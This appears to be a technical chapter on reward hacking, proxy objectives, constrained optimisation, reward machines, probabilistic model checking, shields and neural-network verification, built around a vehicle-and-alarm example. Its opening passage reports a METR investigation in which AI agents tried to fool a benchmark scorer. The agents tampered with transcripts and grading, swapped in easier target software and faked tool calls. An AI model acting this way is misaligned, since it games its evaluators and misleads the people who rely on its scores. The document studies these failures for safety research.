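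The main independent account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the attack seemed to aim mainly at learning how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could already produce a correct flag for any task. They didn't think this was enough, because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

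The implemented score was a proxy because it checked the flag but not the method. The agents' projects closely fit the categories of Everitt and colleagues. Some tried to alter the transcripts, which would have corrupted the scorer's input, and others tried to tamper with the grading process. A third group tried to replace the target software with an easier version. METR found faked tool calls, all of them small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. By 13 July, it had seen no general method of fooling the scorer succeed.

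METR worked on site for six days and delegated much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation can't establish whether optimising a reward caused it. It does document agents acting on their scorer instead of doing the task, based on a wrong guess about how the scorer worked. Users who keep the details of a score secret therefore can't assume that agents will ignore the scoring process.

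### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Most objectives are proxies, because users can rarely write down everything they care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make the true outcome worse. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

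J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can reduce the true reward.

In their example of the definition, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the user values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

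The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that from some policy in the set, the action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions don't increase in the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls, and an open set contains policies that differ in that direction. The result still applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open sets.

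The theorem assumes a finite world whose state the agent sees, so it doesn't apply directly to agents with memory. But the same argument works in the corridor. Let G be the fraction of runs in which the vehicle goes through a clear junction and H the fraction in which it enters a hazard. The objective is G − cH. If the designer can vary both the memory and the policy, G and H can change independently, so any two objectives with different values of c form a hackable pair. For example, if c = 5 is a proxy for c = 20, the agent with k = 0.599 scores 0.59 under the proxy and slightly less than zero under the true objective. An agent that always stops scores zero under both, so the two objectives rank the two agents in opposite orders.

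Optimising with c = 5 still need not do harm, because the best agent for c = 5, which has perfect memory and stops for every alarm, is also the best for c = 20. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies, as long as at least two of them behave differently. A designer choosing among twenty candidate agents is therefore in a better position than one who optimises freely by gradient.

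*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and it counts the proxy as hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the agent with k = 0.895, which has a true reward of 0.53 at c = 20, the proxy with c = 5 isn't hackable, because its best agent has a true reward of 0.72. The memory score is hackable, because its best agent has a true reward of −1.1, even though the score had a correlation of about +0.14 with the true reward over the reference agent's runs, before the score was optimised.

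### Limiting the average

Instead of choosing a price for hazards, the user can set a limit. Suppose the design procedure maximises G, the rate of clear passages, while keeping H at or below 2%. The standard method adds a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that works as an adjustable price, and forms

L = G − λ(H − 0.02).

Gradient ascent adjusts the agent to raise L. After each step, the procedure raises λ if H is above the limit and lowers it if H is below. The user no longer has to guess c, because λ takes its place.

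In the corridor, with the usual policy, G = 0.72 + 0.18(1 − k) and H = 0.1(1 − k). The best agent that respects the limit has k = 0.8 and G = 0.756. This is higher than the 0.72 of an agent with perfect memory because losing one alarm in five lets the vehicle through some junctions where the alarm was false. A procedure that maximises reward under a limit will use up the whole allowance if violations increase reward.

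Training with the multiplier also has trouble finding this agent. Below λ = 1.8 the gradient lowers k, and above 1.8 it raises k. At 1.8 every value of k gives the same L, so no fixed λ singles out k = 0.8. With small steps, k and λ circle around the solution. The agents may meet the limit on average over training while the last one breaks it, so the designer has to check the agent that training returns.

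*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why a single reward can't generally replace a limit. It gives five axioms about a user's preferences between probability distributions over histories. The axioms all hold exactly when a reward function, with a discount that may depend on the step, can represent those preferences. Under one axiom, independence, a user who prefers A to B should still prefer the mixture containing A when each is mixed with the same chance of C.

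A user who accepts hazards in at most 2% of runs violates this axiom. Let A be the agent with perfect memory, B the agent with k = 0.7, and C an agent that always stops. B has G = 0.774 but enters hazards in 3% of runs, which is over the limit, so the user prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss before each run decides whether C drives instead. Mixed with C, B has a violation rate of 1.5% and G = 0.387, while A has G = 0.36. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the user now prefers the one containing B, and no reward function can reproduce both choices.

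A limit on the average violation rate also guarantees little about any particular run. The agent with k = 0.8 enters a hazard in 2% of all runs, but in 20% of the runs that contain one. A vehicle that passes 100 junctions a day and enters a hazard at 2% of them has an 87% chance of entering at least one each day. Averaging over different conditions can also hide a high rate in some of them. If four fifths of the corridors have 10 blank steps and one fifth have 200, the revised agent from the first section (w = 0.99, p = 0.4%) has an average violation rate of 1.5%, which is within the limit, but its rate in the long corridors is 5.6%.

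Only a limit of zero closes this gap. A cost that can't be negative and averages zero must be zero in every run, except runs with probability zero. No agent covered by the theorems of Velicheti and colleagues can meet this limit in the corridor.

### Requirements about whole runs

Linear temporal logic lets a user state a requirement that is true or false of each run. Its main operators are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F (this G is unrelated to the passage rate above). The formula G ¬hazard means the vehicle never enters a hazard, and F passed means it eventually gets through the junction. The agent that always stops satisfies the first formula but not the second. A user can require a formula to hold in every run or with at least a given probability, such as 98%, and a verifier can check either requirement against a finite model.

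G(alarm → G ¬go) means that once the alarm sounds, the vehicle never goes again. Unlike G ¬hazard, this formula refers only to events that a log can record. If every hazard triggers the alarm, an agent that satisfies the formula never enters a hazard. If the alarm misses some hazards, the agent can satisfy the formula in every run and still drive into one.

A reward machine turns such a requirement into rewards. It is a small automaton that reads events, updates its own state, and pays a reward that depends on that state. The corridor needs two machine states:

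| Machine state | Event that changes it | Reward for going | Reward for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| no alarm so far | alarm, to "alarm has sounded" | +1 | 0 |
| alarm has sounded | none until the next run | −c | 0 |

This generalises the earlier alarm log. The machine has the same two states as the agent, but θ does not affect how the machine moves between them. The next table compares the scores for an agent that stops when alarmed and goes when calm.

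| Basis of the score | Expected score | Effect of gradient ascent on memory |
|---|---|---|
| real hazards, c = 1 | 0.8 − 0.08k | erases it |
| real hazards, c = 20 | −1.1 + 1.82k | improves it |
| agent's own memory, any c | 1 − 0.28k | erases it |
| reward machine, c = 1 | 0.44 + 0.28k | improves it |

The extra state is necessary because the user prefers going to stopping unless an alarm has sounded, and then prefers stopping. Bowling and colleagues' axioms rule out this reversal, because they require that adding the same earlier step to two histories not change which one the user prefers. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action therefore can't express this preference. Bowling and colleagues do allow the designer to compute rewards from a richer stream of observations than the agent's, and a reward machine can supply the missing history in that stream.

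An agent trained with a reward machine can still violate the original formula. "Always" gives every step the same importance, but discounting reduces the weight of late violations. At a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 50 counts for about 0.5% of an immediate one. The agent may also gain more reward from a violation than it loses to the penalty, so the designer still needs to check the trained agent against the original formula.

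### Designing the reward by gradient

The reward that trains an agent best need not be the user's own objective. With c = 20 and a re-optimised policy, the true objective has the plateau described earlier for k below about 0.60. With c = 1, the reward machine has no plateau: going when calm is the best choice at every k, and the slope for k is 0.28 throughout. Training on this simpler reward leads to perfect memory, and so to the best score on the true objective.

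*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) treats the choice of training reward as an optimisation problem. The designer's objective stays fixed, and the agent gets a separate reward with adjustable parameters. The agent uses this reward to plan a limited number of steps ahead and chooses actions by a softmax rule. The algorithm estimates how the designer's objective changes with the agent's action probabilities, multiplies this by how those probabilities change with the reward parameters, and uses the result to take a gradient step in those parameters. Under conditions on the environment and the step sizes, the parameters converge to stable points of an approximate gradient, which are typically local optima. The agent's internal state follows a fixed update rule, and only the reward changes.

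They tested the method on a small grid where a simulated bird searches for worms that are never more than six steps away. An agent that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from a modified reward. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead all improved, and they approached the best possible score when the reward had a separate parameter for every observation and action. When they gave the agents a map with missing walls, learning took more than ten times as long, but the agents still reached the optimum because their rewards had adapted to compensate for the wrong map.

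That result makes the agent harder to inspect, because reward values that compensate for a bad map no longer match what the designer wants, and an inspector can learn little about the agent's purpose from them. The method also depends on the designer's objective being right. If that objective sets the hazard penalty at c = 1, a better training reward will only lead more reliably to an agent that ignores or forgets alarms.

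### Revising a reward after a failure

Suppose a user trains the alarm agent with c = 1, finds that it enters hazards in 10% of runs, and raises c to 20. The new objective is sound, but training on the old one may have damaged the memory the agent needs. If p has risen to 50% in a corridor of 10 blank steps, the slope for p under the new objective is about −0.035, compared with −16.5 at p = 1%. Re-optimising the policy puts the agent on the plateau, where the slope is zero. The user should restart from an earlier transition rule as well as changing the reward.

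A revision also depends on somebody noticing the failure. The agent that forgets everything gets a perfect memory score of 1, and its own records contain no alarm at any junction, so only a separate record of alarms or hazards would expose the problem. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A reward that looked reliable early in training may therefore need a new check after every further period of optimisation.

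With each correction, the designer learns about the agents that failed, but gradient ascent then produces agents nobody has examined. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues allows for new misrankings among these agents. They recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more limited guarantee. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but it protects only what the true reward measures. If the true reward sets the hazard penalty at c = 1, an agent that always goes earns 0.8, more than the 0.728 earned by a reference agent with good memory. The guarantee therefore holds even though the vehicle enters every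 hazard.

Some failures come from the alarm rather than the reward. If the alarm misses one hazard in 20, an agent with perfect memory that stops for every alarm still enters a hazard in 0.5% of runs. Raising c doesn't change that rate until c passes 144, when the best policy becomes stopping at every junction. The user needs a better alarm to lower the rate while keeping the vehicle moving.

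## What can be proved about an agent with finite memory?

For a finite-state controller in a known POMDP, the Markov chain over pairs of world state and agent state gives the exact probability that the agent breaks a safety requirement. The calculation uses only the finished tables, so it works equally well whether an engineer wrote the transition rule by hand or gradient ascent produced it.

### The product chain

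Write x for the world state, s for the agent state, q(x′ | x, a) for the world's transition probabilities and o(x′) for the observation the agent receives in x′. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

P(x′, s′ | x, s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · q(x′ | x, a) · f_θ(s′ | s, a, o(x′)).

Each term is the product of the chance that the agent picks action a, the chance that the world then moves to x′, and the chance that the memory then moves to s′. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where these chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so the transition has probability 0.15. Once the designer has fixed π and f_θ, no choices remain, so these probabilities describe the chain completely.

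Let v(x, s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe world state from the pair (x, s). Three rules determine it:

- v(x, s) = 1 if x is unsafe.
- v(x, s) = 0 if no sequence of possible transitions leads from the pair to an unsafe state.
- Otherwise, v(x, s) = Σ P(x′, s′ | x, s) · v(x′, s′), where the sum covers all next pairs.

The second rule is needed because a vehicle that has stopped for good stays in the same pair forever. Without it, the third rule would give only v = v for that pair, which any number satisfies.

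In the alarm example, the corridor contributes 44 pairs when T = 10: hazard or clear, 0 to 10 blank steps remaining, and calm or alarmed. A calm agent in a run with a hazard will enter it, so v = 1. Let u_t be the value for an alarmed agent with t blank steps remaining. At the junction u_0 = 0, and before that

u_t = p · 1 + (1 − p) · u_(t−1).

The solution is u_T = 1 − (1 − p)^T. Suppose the agent always stores the alarm (w = 1) and forgets it with probability p = 0.001 at each blank step. Then u_10 is 0.009955. Hazards occur in 10% of runs, so the violation rate is 0.000996, which meets the requirement that the agent go into a hazard in at most 0.001 of runs.

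The same method handles many requirements in temporal logic. A small automaton reads the events of the run, as the reward machine did in the corridor, and its state becomes a third component of the chain. For G(alarm → G ¬go), the automaton enters a failure state if the vehicle goes once an alarm has occurred, and the checker computes the probability of reaching that state.

### How model checkers solve the equations

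PRISM and Storm are programs that build such chains and solve their equations, a method known as probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The user describes the system in a short modelling language or in Python, the tool generates all reachable states, and a solver computes the requested probability. The tool can also produce diagnostic information, such as the part of the model responsible for a failure. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists three possible outcomes: the requirement holds, the requirement fails, or the tool runs out of time or memory. The first two results are reliable only if the software is correct.

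Large models need iterative solvers, which can stop too early. Suppose a vehicle repeats its route until it either enters a hazard or goes out of service, and each has a one in ten million chance per trip. The probability that it ever enters a hazard is 0.5. Value iteration starts from an estimate of 0 and reaches 0.0000001 after one round. A tool that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.000001 would stop there and report 0.0000001 as the risk. Interval iteration avoids this by raising a lower bound from 0 and reducing an upper bound from 1 until the two nearly meet.

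Rounding can still produce a wrong verdict. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested a small chain whose true probability exceeded a limit of 0.5 by 10^(-18). Storm reported that the chain met the limit, even when set to use a sound method, and was correct only with exact fractions. PRISM's default method also failed. Hartmanns prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the corridor, the margin between 0.000996 and 0.001 is over four in a million, far too wide for rounding errors of this size to matter.

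### Why checking is easier than searching

For a fixed controller, the number of pairs is at most the number of world states times the number of agent states, and the time to solve the equations grows polynomially with that number. But the number of world states can be huge. Twenty components that are each on or off give about a million world states, and an agent with ten bits of memory raises this to about a billion pairs. In the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, a children's board game has 90 states in a reduced version and about 22,500 in the full one.

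Regular structure can make very large models manageable. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used chains with more than 10^10 states, stored in compressed form. Kwiatkowska and her colleagues also warn that analysis takes much more computation when failure probabilities are very low or the system has many components. For a recurrent network, the table of pairs would be infinite, so verifiers need other tools, such as barrier functions.

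Finding a good controller is much harder than checking one, because the entries of the tables become unknowns. Junges and colleagues show that all controllers with a given number of agent states correspond to one chain whose transition probabilities are polynomials in those unknowns. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) notes that the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of agent states, while the number of unknowns grows quadratically. The search is NP-hard even for an agent with no memory, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

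The corridor's polynomial is 0.1(1 − w(1 − p)^T), which can be solved by hand. With w = 1 and T = 10, the agent meets the 0.001 limit whenever p is at most about 0.1004%. The designer can therefore keep taking gradient steps without a new proof as long as w stays at 1, p stays below that value and the policy doesn't change.

If the designer puts no limit on memory, the search becomes undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some agent's probability of reaching its goal without first entering a bad state is above the threshold. A program could check controllers with one agent state, then two, and so on, and stop when one passes, but if none passes, it can never safely stop. The best agent may need infinite memory, and *Search and Explore* (2023) stresses that a finite-state controller that attains the maximum generally doesn't exist. Gradient ascent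 doesn't make the problem decidable, but the designer can stop at any controller that is good enough and check that one.

### A correct proof about the wrong corridor

The proof for the alarm agent assumes a corridor with ten blank steps and an alarm that never misses a hazard. If the real delay is 100 steps, the same agent enters a hazard in 0.95% of runs, nine and a half times the limit. The solver's proof is still correct for the model it was given, but that model has the wrong delay.

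| Real corridor | Violation rate | Limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 blank steps, no missed hazards | 0.000996 | met |
| 11 blank steps, no missed hazards | 0.00109 | broken |
| 10 blank steps, alarm misses 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.00109 | broken |
| 100 blank steps, no missed hazards | 0.0095 | broken |

The agent meets the limit so narrowly that one extra blank step breaks it. Maximising reward under a limit tends to produce such narrow margins. A verdict of "met" doesn't show the margin, so it is useful to also vary the model's assumptions and see how small a change alters the verdict.

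If the user repeats the check with T = 100, it fails and the tool can return a counterexample. Hensel and colleagues explain that a counterexample to a limit on probability may need many runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. A single run in which the vehicle enters a hazard isn't enough, because the requirement permits some of those. In the corridor, the agent forgets the alarm at the first blank step in one such run, at the second in another, and so on. Each run has a probability of about 0.0001, and the smallest counterexample contains 11 of them. Such lists quickly become unreadable, so Storm can instead return the smallest part of the model's code that is enough to break the requirement.

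Engineers accept this dependence on a model when they have good evidence for the model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe uses in airbags, railways, satellites and pacemakers, where industry standards set acceptable failure rates. The pacemaker analyses combine a model of the device with a probabilistic model of the heart, so their results also depend on how well the heart model matches real patients. For an agent in an open environment, engineers must model a much larger world, usually with less evidence about it.

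### Proving a bound for many possible worlds

Instead of one number for each transition probability, the user can supply a range. *Interval models* set a lower and an upper bound for every transition, and the solver looks for the worst combination. In the equation for v, it replaces the fixed probabilities with whichever permitted ones make the sum largest:

v(x, s) = max over permitted P of Σ P(x′, s′ | x, s) · v(x′, s′).

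PRISM and Storm can both solve such equations, as *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes.

A range for the length of the corridor shows how this works. Suppose the corridor ends after each blank step with probability e, so that its average length is 1/e. In a run with a hazard, the probability that an alarmed agent will forget before the junction satisfies u = p + (1 − p)(1 − e)u, which gives

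u = p / (p + e − pe).

With p = 0.001 and e = 0.1, the average length is 10 steps, the violation rate is 0.00099, and the agent passes. If the user knows only that e lies between 0.01 and 0.1, the worst case is e = 0.01, which gives a rate of 0.0091. The agent then fails, but the designer can use the equation to find a value of p that meets the limit. Lowering p to 0.0001 reduces the worst-case rate to 0.00099, so the agent passes for every e in the range.

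A worst-case guarantee of this kind covers every world in the set, however likely each one is, but no world outside it. The bound is valid but may be much higher than the true risk, because solvers usually let each transition take its worst value independently of the others. In the corridor, the solver may even use different values of e for a calm agent and an alarmed one, although a real corridor can't respond to the agent's memory.

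Searching for the best agent is no easier when the world's probabilities are uncertain. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search is equivalent to a game against an environment that may change the probabilities at every step. It is undecidable whether some agent can keep the probability of staying safe above a given threshold. An algorithm can decide whether some agent can stay safe in every possible run, although the time needed may grow exponentially. This problem is decidable because it depends only on which world states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of those to track.

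### Learning the ranges from data

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to estimate the ranges. The user counts how often each transition occurs and computes a confidence interval for its probability, for example the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for counts of successes and failures. To be 95% confident in the whole model, the user divides the remaining 5% among all the transitions. With at least 95% confidence, the true world then lies in the learned set, so any worst-case bound over the set also holds for it.

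In the corridor, it takes a lot of data to show that an agent narrowly meets the limit. Suppose the user knows everything except how often the alarm misses a hazard. The agent with p = 0.001 and T = 10 meets the limit only if the alarm misses fewer than about 4.5 hazards in 100,000. To establish this at 95% confidence, the user must record about 81,000 runs with a hazard, and the alarm must miss none of them. With a better memory (p = 0.0001), the alarm may miss up to 0.9% of hazards, and about 410 such runs are enough.

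Dividing the 5% among more unknown probabilities increases the number of runs slowly. Ten unknowns would require about 60% more runs, and a million would require nearly five times as many. The 95% applies to the method of collecting data, so up to one dataset in 20 may produce a set that leaves out the true world. It holds only if the samples are independent and come from the world in which the agent will operate. If somebody lengthens the corridor after the user has collected the data, the 95% no longer applies.

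Schnitzer and colleagues improve on separate intervals by using known connections between transitions. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels, and its chance of success at each position is a known weighted sum of the channels' reliabilities. Suppose they infer from data that one reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9 and the other between 0.6 and 0.7. At a position that weights them equally, the chance of success must then be between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. Using these connections makes the calculation harder, and NP-hard in general, so they solve simpler problems whose sets are slightly too large but still contain the true world.

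### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that could break the requirement. A designer usually builds one from a Markov model and a formula in temporal logic (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*). In the corridor, a shield could keep its own record of whether the alarm has sounded and, once it has, block "go" for the rest of the run. If every hazard triggers the alarm, the vehicle never enters a hazard, even if the agent forgets every alarm.

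Like a proof, the shield depends on its model. It can't protect the vehicle from a hazard that the alarm misses, and it must clear its log before the next run. A designer who believes that the corridor has ten blank steps might set it to clear the log shortly after the tenth. In a corridor of 100 steps, the shield would then erase the alarm long before the vehicle reached the junction, and the vehicle would enter hazards at the agent's own rate of 0.0095. A shield built from the same wrong model as the proof therefore adds no protection against that error.

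A shield can also stop gradient ascent from teaching the agent to remember. Once the shield blocks "go" after every alarm, the agent that goes when calm and stops when alarmed earns 0.72 however good its memory is. The slope for memory is therefore zero, and training does not push the agent to remember the alarm. Without the shield, it may behave much worse than it did in training.

Yang and colleagues identify two further problems with shields, which are that many assume perfect sensors and that a learning procedure that ignores the blocked actions may settle on a poor policy. Their alternative multiplies each action's probability by its estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the 36% chance of a hazard after an alarm, an agent that would go half the time instead goes 39% of the time. They prove that the adjusted policy is at least as safe as the original,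 according to the safety estimates. But an agent that would always go still always goes, because rescaling returns its only action to probability 1. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the training objective.

### Requirements that don't fit the formulas

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls the goal of making systems behave as desired "fraught with ambiguity" until somebody chooses a formal model. The model comes with a list of basic statements, each true or false in every state, and a formula can combine only these. In the corridor, "the vehicle is in the hazard" is easy to define, but "the vehicle frightened a passenger" needs a model of passengers and a test for fright. A proof that leaves these out can't establish anything about passengers or fright. It also can't establish anything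 about unforeseen side effects, because nobody has put them on the list.

Other concerns involve comparing runs, whereas a linear temporal logic formula is evaluated on each run separately. For example, a user may want the vehicle to stop *because* the alarm sounded. An agent that always stops satisfies G(alarm → G ¬go) in every run, although the alarm has no effect on it. To detect this, the user has to compare how often the agent stops with and without an alarm. A model checker can compute both probabilities, but the formula doesn't refer to them. Privacy also requires a comparison, since whether a bystander can infer the alarm from the vehicle's movements depends on how runs with an alarm differ from runs without one.

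People may also change their behaviour in response to the agent. If pedestrians learn that the vehicle nearly always stops, more of them may step into its path, and the hazard rate will no longer be 10%. The user can widen the range for that rate, but has to decide how far before there is any data on how people behave once the agent is in use.

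## What can be proved when the agent's memory is a neural network?

A recurrent network's memory can take infinitely many values, so verifiers compute with sets of values instead of listing every pair of world state and agent state. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works.

### Carrying an interval through a network

The one-number network from the first section sets its memory h to 1 when the alarm sounds and multiplies h by 0.95 at each blank step. Suppose a small trained network now replaces the fixed threshold at the junction. It computes

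g = 0.3 − ReLU(h) + ReLU(h − 0.5),

and the agent goes if g is above 0. The function ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. After an alarm and up to 17 blank steps, h lies between 0.4 and 1, and the requirement is that the agent stop for every h in that range.

Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
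|---|---|---|
| h | 0.4 | 1 |
| ReLU(h) | 0.4 | 1 |
| ReLU(h − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| g | 0.3 − 1 + 0 = −0.7 | 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.4 |

The interval in the last row contains every value that g can take, and possibly some that it can't. It overlaps the unsafe region, where g is above 0, so the check is inconclusive. If it had missed that region, the verifier would have proved the network safe for the whole range. Marzari and colleagues also define a verdict for the opposite case. If the computed set lies entirely inside the unsafe region, the policy violates the requirement.

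In this case the network is safe, because g only ranges from −0.2 to −0.1. The computed interval is too wide because its upper end combines the smallest value of ReLU(h), which occurs at h = 0.4, with the largest value of ReLU(h − 0.5), which occurs at a different point, h = 1.

Linear bound propagation tracks how each quantity depends on h. For h between 0.4 and 1, the second ReLU never exceeds the line (5/6)(h − 0.4). Substituting this line gives g ≤ −1/30 − h/6, which is at most −0.1 over this range. The bound is negative, so one pass proves the network safe.

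### Exact search and its cost

A constraint solver looks for an input that breaks the requirement. It treats each ReLU as two cases, off and on, and the network is linear once each ReLU's case is fixed. For h between 0.4 and 0.5, the second ReLU is off and g = 0.3 − h, which is above 0 only if h is below 0.3. For h between 0.5 and 1, it is on and g is always −0.2. Neither case allows a violation, so the solver has proved the requirement. If the range started at 0.25 instead, the solver would return a counterexample such as h = 0.27.

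With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 10^30 for a hundred neurons. Solvers can rule out many combinations early, but the problem is NP-hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows why by translating logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy every clause of the puzzle, and a second output becomes positive if any input isn't exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that violates the network's requirement amounts to solving the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

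Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier computes bounds and, if they are inconclusive, splits the problem and tries again on each part. With plain intervals, splitting the junction network's range into four equal parts is enough, because the upper bound on g is then −0.05 on each part. Verifiers for larger networks often split on whether a neuron is on or off, because this makes the linear bounds tighter. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially.

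### What current tools can solve

The competition in July 2026 included 3,373 problems in its main track, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and then computed linear bounds, without branching, solved 46%.

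| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the requirements for the large classifier allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems on a set of much smaller image classifiers, even though the set's designer had trained them to be robust. The designer had chosen the set to include hard cases.

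The proofs also depend on the verifier's software being correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A tool loses points for a wrong "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that others can check.

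Rounding makes even counterexamples uncertain, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Since 2026 the organisers have treated a counterexample as decisive only if its input meets the stated conditions exactly and the network's output, computed with fixed software, breaks the requirement with no tolerance allowed. A counterexample whose output falls short of breaking the requirement by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but doesn't overturn another tool's proof.

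A single counterexample tells a designer that a policy fails but not how widely. Enumeration tries to find every unsafe input in the allowed range, so the designer can see where to collect more data or retrain. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. Marzari and colleagues report these results for a collision-avoidance task:

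| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP (bounds) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe is about 21,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, which makes it practical to repeat during design. But it leaves 9.5% of the unsafe region unmarked, so an input outside the region it returns may still be unsafe. PREMAP takes longer and avoids the error, but also leaves about 9% of the region unmarked. On Dubin's rejoin, a harder task in the same comparison, RF-ProVe found 90% of the region in 66 seconds and PREMAP found 79% in 656 seconds. All these benchmarks test single decisions under sensor noise, made by networks without memory.

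### From one decision to a whole run

In a closed loop, each action changes what the agent sees next. Checking a whole run therefore means passing sets of states through the policy and the world in turn. If the set computed at one step includes states that can't occur, those states become part of the input to the next step.

Suppose the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the corridor's centre line, and the walls are 2 metres from that line. At each step the policy steers back by half the current offset x, so the new offset is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. A verifier that bounds the offset and the steering separately gets a range of −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for the steering. Adding the two gives a new offset between −1.5 and 1.5. This interval grows by half at every step, so it extends past the walls after two steps and reaches ±58 metres after ten, when the true offset is at most a millimetre.

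Splitting the starting interval helps, but the number of parts needed grows quickly with the horizon. About 29 parts are enough to prove ten steps safe, while fifty steps would need about 320 million. Linear bounds solve this example exactly, because they keep the connection between offset and steering. With a real network, replacing ReLUs with straight lines adds some error at each step. Marzari and colleagues report that a representative method of this kind produces more conservative sets as the horizon grows, and needs repeated splitting to control them. They also note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so whole runs have no equivalent of the competition's success rates.

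The longer horizon matters because a series of decisions can end in a hazard even when each one is acceptable on its own, as with the agent that forgets the alarm.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function avoids following the run step by step. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x of the closed loop, which includes both the world and the agent's memory. Let F(x) be the next state. Three conditions must hold:

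- B(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

B then starts at or below zero and no step can raise it above zero, so a run of any length never reaches an unsafe state. For the steering example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works because it is at most 0 at the start and above 0 at the walls, and halving the offset can't make it positive.

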